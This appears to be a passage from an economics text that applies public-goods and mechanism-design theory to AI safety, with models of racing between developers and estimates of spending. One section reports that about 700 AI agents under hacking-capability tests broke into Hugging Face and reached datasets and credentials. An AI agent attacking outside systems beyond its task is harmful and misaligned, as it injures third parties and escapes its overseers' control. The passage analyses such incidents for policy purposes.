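The theorem rules out perfect efficiency but doesn't measure the loss, which may be small if the hidden information matters little to others. If the damage becomes visible after the release, the agency can charge A for the other developers' losses, and A will then take the full harm into account. This works only if the agency can identify A as the cause and A can afford to pay, so it helps little with a disaster that would bankrupt A.

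Correlated information offers another way out, since all three impossibility results for mechanisms where honesty is only an equilibrium depend partly on information being independent. If the other developers had also noticed signs of the danger, the agency could reward A when its report matched theirs and fine it when it didn't. But Jehiel and Moldovanu note that such schemes may require unlimited payments.

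### When the central body fails

These theorems assume a central body that knows how likely each value is, keeps its promises and wants the best outcome its rules can achieve. Real agencies often fall short on all three. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge also applies to an agency that designs a mechanism, because the agency needs facts about the people it will deal with. For instance, the rule that Erika and Peter should trade only if their values differ by at least $250 is right only for the distribution of values in the example.

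An agency may also be unable to commit to its own rules. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who receives bids of $9, $5 and $2 should charge $5. If nobody else sees the bids, the auctioneer can invent one of $8 and charge that instead. Similarly, if a developer shows that it can test its models cheaply, the regulator may demand more tests next year, so the developer has reason to hide its low costs from the start.

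George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. Suppose a rule would raise an industry's profits by $50 million and cost a million customers $60 each. The firms have good reason to lobby for the rule, although it lowers total surplus by $10 million. Few customers will spend a day fighting it to save $60, because defeating the rule is a public good for all of them.

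Even if the head of an agency is honest, its staff may collude with the firms they inspect, a problem Jean Tirole analysed in 1986. If an inspector finds a fault that would cost a developer $10 million to fix, the developer would pay a great deal to keep it out of the report, perhaps by offering the inspector a job later. The agency can pay inspectors a bonus for each fault they report, but they may then report faults that don't exist.

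An agency may also use a mechanism to raise money for itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyse the case where Erika and Peter can trade only through a broker who maximises profit. The broker allows a sale only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least $500. The expected gain from trade falls from $141 to $83, and the broker keeps half of the $83.

Markets need a competent state too. Coase's bargains depend on courts that decide who holds which rights and enforce contracts, and a permit market needs inspectors who measure emissions. The American sulphur dioxide market collapsed after court decisions and new regulations, even though firms could still trade within what remained of it. A regulator that serves polluters could set a tax too low, but in a permit market it could also give them all the permits or ignore their violations. Some arrangements still require the state to know more than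 others. A court that enforces the sale of a piano needs to know what the two people agreed, whereas a government that sets a Pigouvian tax needs an estimate of the harm.

### Comparing real institutions

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the common practice of justifying government intervention by comparing real markets with an ideal allocation, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets would spend too little on research, partly because inventors can't fully insure themselves against failure or collect payment from everyone who benefits. Demsetz objected that a market's shortfall from the ideal doesn't show that a government would do better, since it may face the same costs and has to work with the same people. If inventors would put in less effort once fully insured, for example, a government insurance scheme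 would have that problem too.

Demsetz wanted economists to compare the institutions that are actually available. For each one, they would estimate what it would achieve with the information people have and the incentives they face, then subtract the cost of running it. This standard doesn't favour markets in advance, because it also rules out comparing a real agency with an ideal market.

If the hundred residents fund the barrier voluntarily, it almost never gets built, so the expected gain is close to zero. The flat charge gains them $1,000 on average. If the government instead raised the $4,000 through a wage tax that wasted 40 cents per dollar, the $1,600 lost would leave the residents $600 worse off in total. Even the flat charge is valuable only if the government can recognise a good project. If half of all proposed barriers were worth just $30 per resident and the government built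 every one, the losses on the bad barriers would cancel the gains on the good ones.

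## Which shared AI safety goods meet these conditions?

"AI safety" covers many different things, and ordinary markets supply some of them well. A shared AI safety good is anything that lowers AI risk for others besides the party that provides it. Examples include a published method for catching faults in a model and a developer's decision to delay a release. These goods differ in who benefits and whose contribution determines the result, so a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

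### An attack on an outsider

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents it ran broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

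Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, which its services use to identify themselves. It found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack. The Stack reported that it also advised its customers to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. If 100,000 customers each spent half an hour on this, and their time was worth $40 an hour, they lost $2 million in total but only $20 each, too little for any of them to sue over.

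OpenAI paid for its own investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which three outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken this computing power from its research budget, which would have delayed research rather than increased spending. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million to support cyber defence among Hugging Face's users. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*.

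This was an externality, because OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes and didn't have to pay for the risk to Hugging Face. The two companies couldn't have bargained beforehand, since neither expected the attack. Even afterwards, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Still, liability could cover much of a harm like this one, because the main victim is a single company and the party responsible has admitted its role and can afford to pay.

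The attack also shows how a developer's precautions can depend on who benefits from them. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the guardrails it uses in production, on the models it serves to customers, would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also found the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. One incident can't establish a general pattern, but this one is what we would expect if developers protect paying customers better than they protect outsiders.

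### Sorting the goods

The table sorts eight goods by the properties that mattered in earlier sections. In the island example, "sum" describes the pumps, "weakest link" the sea wall, and "best shot" the storm forecast.

| | Rival? | Excludable? | How contributions combine | Parties that matter | What goes wrong in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety research** | No: anyone can read it | No | Sum; best shot for a breakthrough | A few large producers, many users | Users don't pay |
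| **Evaluation methods** | No, but a test loses value if models train on its answers | Yes while secret, no once public | Best shot for each test, sum for coverage | Developers, testing firms, agencies | High fixed cost if sold; users don't pay if published |
| **Incident and threat reports** | No | Yes until published | Sum | All developers and likely targets | The reporter bears the cost and others gain |
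| **Security of model weights** | No: preventing a theft protects everyone | No: outsiders are safer whether or not they pay | Close to weakest link | Every developer with a dangerous model | The owner counts only its own loss |
| **Means of verifying claims** | Tools no, inspectors' time yes | Yes, unless the owner publishes the tools | Best shot to invent, weakest link to apply | Developers and governments that distrust each other | Users who would gain don't all pay; those inspected may hide facts |
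| **Restraint in development speed** | No | No | Between sum and weakest link | A handful of leading developers | The developer that slows down pays and others gain |
| **Computing power for safety work** | Yes | Yes | Each buyer uses its own | Chip makers, cloud firms, researchers | Little, apart from sellers' market power |
| **Reliability that customers see** | No: one fix serves every customer | Yes: it comes with the product | Each developer supplies its own | Each developer and its customers | Little, if customers can judge quality |

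Published research comes closest to the textbook public good. Evaluation methods can move between categories, as the suite of safety tests did in earlier sections. Publishing a test may put its answers into new models' training data, and the test then measures memory instead of ability. A tester may therefore have a good reason to keep some questions secret and sell access.

Incident reports are useful to companies that had no part in the incident. Forlini notes that after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI company Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three unrelated cases in which its agents had done the same kind of thing. But a company that reports an incident risks embarrassment and legal trouble and learns nothing new from its own report, so it gains only if others report their incidents in return.

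In a members-only exchange, members can share reports in return for reports from others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, shares safety information among its members, which makes that information a club good. Suppose a report costs $1 million to prepare and is worth $400,000 to each of four members, so together they gain $600,000 by paying for it. If thirty outsiders would each gain $100,000 from reading it, keeping it secret forgoes $3 million in benefits. But if publication would also help criminals do $5 million of damage, the members should keep the report to themselves. A club is therefore better suited to sharing details of an unrepaired weakness than general lessons from an old accident.

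The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Developers have a private reason to guard their weights, which are also an expensive trade secret. Outsiders' safety depends mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of theft is 1% for two of them and 10% for the third. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is 11.8%. Halving the risk at one of the careful developers lowers this only to 11.3%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 6.9%. The other developers may therefore do best to help the careless one pay for security, as with the landowner on soft ground.

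Verification means checking a developer's claims, for example that it ran certain tests before a release or that it isn't training a larger model in secret. Once someone has invented a reliable tool for this, many can use it, but skilled people are harder to share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the time people have to check the work of AI agents will become the main limit on what those agents can usefully do. In its model, firms gain by deploying agents whose work nobody has checked, while others bear part of the risk. The paper calls for governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good. But an hour of an expert's time is rival, so publishing tools won't help much if nobody is free to use them.

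How much one developer's restraint helps depends on where the danger comes from. If each developer's work adds its own chance of an accident, one developer's delay reduces the total risk regardless of what the others do. If the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a particular kind of system, three cautious developers achieve little while a fourth continues. There are few enough developers to negotiate with one another, but each would prefer the others to slow down.

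Computing power is an ordinary private good. A processor running one safety experiment can't run another at the same time, and its owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. If safety researchers can't afford enough of it, they are probably short of money in general because nobody pays them for the public benefit of their results. A government that gives them free computing power supports a public good only if they publish what they learn.

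Reliability that customers see is non-rival in the strict sense, because one repair helps all of a product's users. But the developer can charge each of them, so it has much the same reason to supply reliability as a carmaker has to supply comfortable seats. By the definition above, computing power and this kind of reliability are shared safety goods only if they also make people other than the buyer safer.

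### Safety work that also improves AI

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to apply the theory of public goods to AI safety. They argue that developers pay for safety measures themselves while the benefits spread across borders, so companies and countries are tempted to rely on each other's efforts. In their account, the final good, a low risk from AI, is public, but the computing power, funding and skilled staff needed to provide it are rival and excludable. States may also keep some of the tools secret to preserve an advantage over other states.

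They also match parts of the problem to the three ways in which contributions combine. Common safety standards need many contributors. Every country that develops or uses AI needs basic monitoring, because a failure in one place can harm people elsewhere. A single well-funded team could produce a breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended.

Their main caution is that safety measures often require advanced AI or lead to it, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, for example, tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. It could help people supervise the model, but it could also help them build more powerful and riskier ones.

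Blomquist and colleagues consider some safety work fairly easy to separate from capability, including incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. Work on making models more reliable, or on training them to pursue their developers' aims, is much harder to separate. They list evaluation in both groups, because simple test protocols add little to capability but some tests need sophisticated AI reasoning. A funder therefore can't tell from a label such as "evaluation research" whether a project is safe to share.

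The overlap changes how much support a project deserves. Suppose a technique costs a developer $4 million and makes its product $5 million more profitable. The developer will pay for it anyway, so a subsidy would add nothing. Whether the developer should publish the technique is a separate question. If publishing would give others $6 million in safety benefits but cause $8 million in harm by speeding up risky development, the developer should keep the technique secret. If the harm were $2 million, paying the developer to publish could make sense. Companies also have a reason to describe capability work as safety work, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that this "safety-washing" could discredit the whole approach.

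They raise two further objections to calling AI safety a global public good. The label may spread responsibility so widely that the few companies and states with the most control over AI feel less responsible. And if everyone expects companies to give away their safety advances, companies may invest less in them.

### Do buyers and reputation reward safety?

If customers reward careful companies, the market may already supply much of the safety people want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, acknowledged that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, and that the risk of this damage might outweigh short-term pressure to cut corners. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took a related position in September 2026. According to the news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry didn't need a general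 slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Reputation had some effect on OpenAI after the attack. The company was preparing to go public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the opening share price. OpenAI published detailed accounts, which many people praised it for, and one of its engineers said it was deliberately slowing research to improve security. These incentives are real, and critics of markets should account for them.

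But reputation mainly rewards safety that buyers notice and care about. Suppose a repair costs a developer $5 million. If it saves customers $8 million and outsiders $1 million, the developer can raise prices enough to cover the cost. If it saves customers $1 million and outsiders $8 million, the total benefit is the same, but the developer can't recover the cost from its customers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure. It points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are difficult to trace. One of its examples is fake intimate images made with AI, which harm people who may never have used the product. Companies that test longer may also lose customers to less careful rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how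 well these work over time.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it also has too little incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a $50 billion company faces a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Preventing it is worth up to $1 billion to society. The company would lose at most $50 billion, so prevention is worth only $50 million to its owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that firms' concern for their own survival leads them to take too little care over rare catastrophes.

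Reputation can become a shared good. If the public can't tell developers apart, an accident at one damages trust in all of them. A careful developer then loses some of the reward for its care, and a careless one passes part of the blame to the others.

### How much do developers spend on safety?

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for investment in AI safety. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it based its concern about underinvestment on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

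Total spending on AI safety would be hard to interpret even if every company published its accounts, because safety work and capability work overlap. Suppose a developer spends $80 million on making its model more capable, $15 million on training it to follow instructions safely and $5 million on testing it for dangerous skills. The safety training also makes the product easier to sell, so it could be left out of the safety total. Safety's share of the spending is 20% if the training is counted and 5% if it isn't. Neither figure measures how much of the spending benefits people outside the company.

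The available evidence is therefore indirect. In a survey cited by *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research also included frequent, smaller problems such as biased decisions. This fits the view that markets neglect catastrophic risks more than everyday faults, but we can't infer the right budget from experts' opinions about priorities.

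Figures for single projects give only a sense of scale. According to the 2026 report, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep rising at the same rate. OpenAI used much less, $4 million to $15 million of computing power, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That was an emergency response, so the figure is a poor guide to the company's regular safety budget.

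A pseudonymous forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that safety needs over a thousand times its present funding. It was written with AI assistance, and its highest dollar figure doesn't match the percentage of GDP it is supposed to be based on, so it is poor evidence of actual spending. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones also said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He estimates it at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, which is 1% of its GDP.

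### How much would be worth spending?

The estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which treats extinction like any other risk to people now alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. The paper's baseline calculation adds three assumptions about AI.

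1. If nobody spends anything, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
2. By then, the average person would have about thirty years left to live. Allowing for this and for the delay, Jones values those years at about 120 times a year's consumption. Removing half of the 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of consumption per person.
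3. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If the country spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, it removes a fraction 1 − 0.5^(10*s*) of that risk.

Jones then calculates that the best share of GDP to spend on safety each year is 15.8%, the point at which another dollar spent on safety is worth exactly the consumption people give up for it. Spending that much lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since all the inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

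The annual percentages are hard to reconcile with his second step. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, but removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years. The equation in Jones's working paper appears to compare the full benefit with one year of the cost instead of ten. If we count all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline saves lives worth about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The table compares the two calculations, using his other assumptions.

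| Assumptions | Best annual share by Jones's equation | Best annual share counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **1% risk** | 15.8% | 0% |
| **2% risk** | 23.2% | 0% |
| **1% risk, and people also value one future generation** | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| **5% risk** | 33% | 8.3% |

Jones's selfish baseline doesn't by itself support spending 1% of GDP, but there is still a strong case for spending if the risk is higher than in that baseline or if people care about their descendants. A 5% risk isn't an extreme assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was asked, though these answers are guesses about an event without precedent.

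Smaller budgets are easier to justify if good projects are available. If the remaining life of each of 340 million Americans is valued at about $7 million, the total is roughly $2.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would therefore be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 240,000. Jones's formula implies a smaller effect, but he chose the formula for illustration, and the first projects a funder picks could be much better or worse than it assumes. The case for spending depends mainly on how much risk a well-chosen project removes, and there is hardly any evidence on this.

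Even a project that easily passes this test may not find a private funder. Suppose it costs $1 billion and saves American lives worth $2 billion. If a developer's staff and owners make up one in ten thousand Americans, their share of the benefit is $200,000. Jones writes that the actions of AI developers have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly not Pareto efficient.

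## Do competing AI developers move faster than they would choose together?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal version of the argument that competing AI developers move faster than they would choose together. In their model, developers decide once how much care to take, and the reward for finishing first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

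A simple game shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, compete for a prize of $100 billion. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that hurries while the other is careful wins 90% of the time, but each developer that hurries adds a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows their expected winnings in billions of dollars, with A's listed first.

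| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A hurries** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry, and each expects $32 billion instead of the $50 billion it would expect if neither did. The pesticide game between Anil and Bala has the same structure.

Both developers being careful can be an equilibrium if the danger is greater. When hurrying adds a 50% chance of disaster, a developer facing a careful rival expects $50 billion from being careful and $45 billion from hurrying, so neither gains by hurrying alone. Both hurrying is also an equilibrium, because a developer facing a hurrying rival expects $12.5 billion from hurrying and only $5 billion from being careful. Once hurrying adds more than an 80% chance of disaster, the only equilibrium is for both to be careful.

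### A prize and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for developers to hurry. One is an externality, because a disaster at one developer would ruin the others too. The other is a contest for commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win by arriving early.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each developer chooses a share for capability research that stays the same throughout the period.

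The catastrophe hazard is the chance per month of an AI disaster, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, or about an 11% chance of disaster. In the model, the hazard rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Slowing down gives developers more time to learn about safety before each stage, but it also exposes everyone to each stage for longer. On Gan's figures, the extra learning lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

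Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if all three developers arrive a month later.

1. If one developer arrives a month earlier, cumulative hazard rises by about *V*/3, because it runs one of the three projects. All three developers then lose a fraction *V*/3 of their expected value, but the one that hurried considers only its own loss.
2. It gains 0.25% from being paid a month sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize.
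3. It therefore keeps speeding up until *V*/3 reaches 2.75%, which means that *V* is about 8.3%.
4. A common rule moves all three together. Arriving a month earlier then adds the whole of *V* and leaves everyone's odds unchanged, so the only gain is the 0.25%. The developers would together choose to slow down until *V* has fallen to 0.25%.

With *N* developers, racing stops where *V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half. With these values, a developer with a year's lead over two rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

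| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Externality removed** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Contest removed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| **Common rule, with at most a year's delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The research shares have to fall so far because the supply of chips doubles every six months in the model. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

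Giving more computing power to safety helps less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing harder. If each had to give 25% to safety, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share.

### Which force matters more?

A Pigouvian tax equal to the other two developers' expected losses would remove the externality but leave the contest for the prize, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Removing only the contest, for instance by drawing lots for the prize, would lower the chance from 75% to 12%.

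The contest's share of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the two multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

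These numbers describe a scenario and aren't a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on its judgement. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them choose that, so the model can't show that real developers race this hard.

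If full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%, and the contest would account for less of the gap, 44% on average. If that chance were below about 12%, impatience and the externality would push developers past a 50% research share even without a prize.

The common rule in the model maximises the developers' expected payoff, not total surplus. Gan leaves out customers, who would wait more than four years longer for the most capable models, and the losses a disaster would cause everyone else. The best rule for society could therefore be faster or slower than this one.

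### More developers, open publication and restraint by one

In Gan's baseline, each new developer brings its own computing power, but the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives.

| Developers | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
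| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

When a developer has more rivals, it bears a smaller share of the harm it causes and can take the prize from more competitors. If each new developer also adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

By the same formula, a single developer would move as slowly as three developers would under a common rule. That isn't enough to recommend a monopoly, because the model has no prices and so leaves out the usual harm from market power.

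In the model, open publication would slow the three developers to the pace of the common rule. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up all three equally, so its own gain from arriving sooner would shrink to a third, in line with its share of the hazard.

By contrast, Blomquist and colleagues worry that sharing safety techniques can speed up risky development. Gan's result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. If findings came out after a delay, the developer that made them would keep a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own.

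Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to a research share of 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Most of the 18-point drop comes from the restrained developer's own project, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't react.

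When one developer holds back slightly, its rivals may speed up rather than slow down. With three developers, this happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each company would be worth without the prize. In Gan's baseline, it is worth exactly three times as much.

### When developers can react to each other

Unlike the developers in Gan's model, the two in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed after seeing what their rival does. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, slower than the developers' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both face the risk of a catastrophe that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold.

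Suppose a developer's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 40% a year, while the same progress by a rival lowers it by 20%. Safety advances at half that speed. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two comparisons determine the outcome.

1. If both race, each developer's profit grows by 40% − 20% = 20% a year. If both pace, it grows half as fast, by 10%. Racing together is therefore worth an extra 10% a year to each, and both prefer it if the hazard is below 10% a year.
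2. Now suppose that one developer is ahead, exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. By racing instead of pacing, the leader raises its own profit growth by half of 40%, or 20% a year. Pacing for a while is better for the leader only if the hazard is above 20% a year.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, *α* is the gain from a developer's own progress, and *β* is the loss from its rival's.

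Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, only permanent pacing is an equilibrium.

Whether competition makes developers move too fast depends on which of these ranges the hazard falls in. At a hazard of 5% a year, the two developers race, but they would also choose to race if they decided together. Competition therefore isn't the cause of their speed, and an agreement that served only their own interests wouldn't slow them down. Outsiders may still want them to slow down, because a disaster could harm other people too, and Fudenberg and Koh count only the developers' lost profits.

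At 15%, both developers would rather pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Their problem resembles that of the landowners building a sea wall. At 25%, a leader at the threshold will pace even if its rival won't. But if safety is already far behind capability, the leader may keep racing at any of these levels, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a developer deploys a model a fixed time after building it, and its rival first sees the model at deployment. A developer that secretly races during this lag gains a lead, which it keeps even if the rival races after finding out. The table adds a discount rate of 25% a year to the example and shows the longest lag at which pacing can last.

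| Catastrophe hazard above the threshold, per year | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | None |
| 11% | Racing and pacing | 8 months |
| 12% | Racing and pacing | 17 months |
| 15% | Racing and pacing | 4 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any length |

Near the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy can determine whether restraint lasts. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models would shorten the detection lag and make pacing easier to sustain. But a shorter lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because with any lag at all, it is an equilibrium for both developers to race at every hazard level.

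### Splitting resources and waiting for others

The effect of adding another developer depends partly on whether it brings new resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). When more firms share the same total resources, they shift some of them from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner on average and is more likely to end in disaster.

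The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they can expect to lose from achieving AGI. Below that size, they can expect to gain from achieving it.

It can be rational to race for something with a negative expected value if a rival's success would be even worse. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and earning its builder $50 billion, and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every developer $100 billion, whoever built it. The winner expects to lose $10 billion, but a developer that lets its rival win expects to lose $40 billion. Each would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody will, each would rather build it first. The two firms that paid an inventor to keep a patent off the market were in a similar position.

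In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical size. A subsidy for computing power could therefore make AI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

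Competition can also make developers too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare when competing firms deploy AI with when deployment would maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, which leads to too little entry.

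This makes the first trial of a new kind of AI agent a best-shot public good, like the storm forecast in the island example. A rule that only delayed deployment would make the problem worse.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online in 2024 and 2025, paired them to play rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The winner received 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

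Unsafe choices also paid more within each round.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner who had chosen unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe, and half that for one who had done so half the time.

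Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found almost no difference. From the second round on, people in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice among gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

The rules help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a participant who also plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A single unsafe step wins the race outright. Even in the 90% group, that step brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the participant can expect to earn about 99 units.

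The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one of the statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the two most detailed models, people who were behind after both players had chosen safe were more likely to choose unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of them (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113). Simpler models show no such tendency. These results are all exploratory, so they need a separate test.

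The experiment gives little direct evidence about firms. Each participant decided alone, for small stakes, and without a board, regulators or customers. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. The setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment includes Gan's contest but not the externality.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The number of players had no consistent effect, and behavior varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what firms would do.

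### Why the models disagree

One source of disagreement is how much developers gain as a group from faster progress. In Gan's model, a month's delay lowers their value by only 0.25%, so they would agree to move very slowly. If it lowered their value by 5% instead, the rule they would choose together would shorten the takeoff period from 69 months to 28 and leave a 53% chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress makes both developers more profitable, so they may prefer to race together. A company that expects AI profits to grow very quickly may therefore see little to gain from a joint slowdown, even if it takes the danger seriously.

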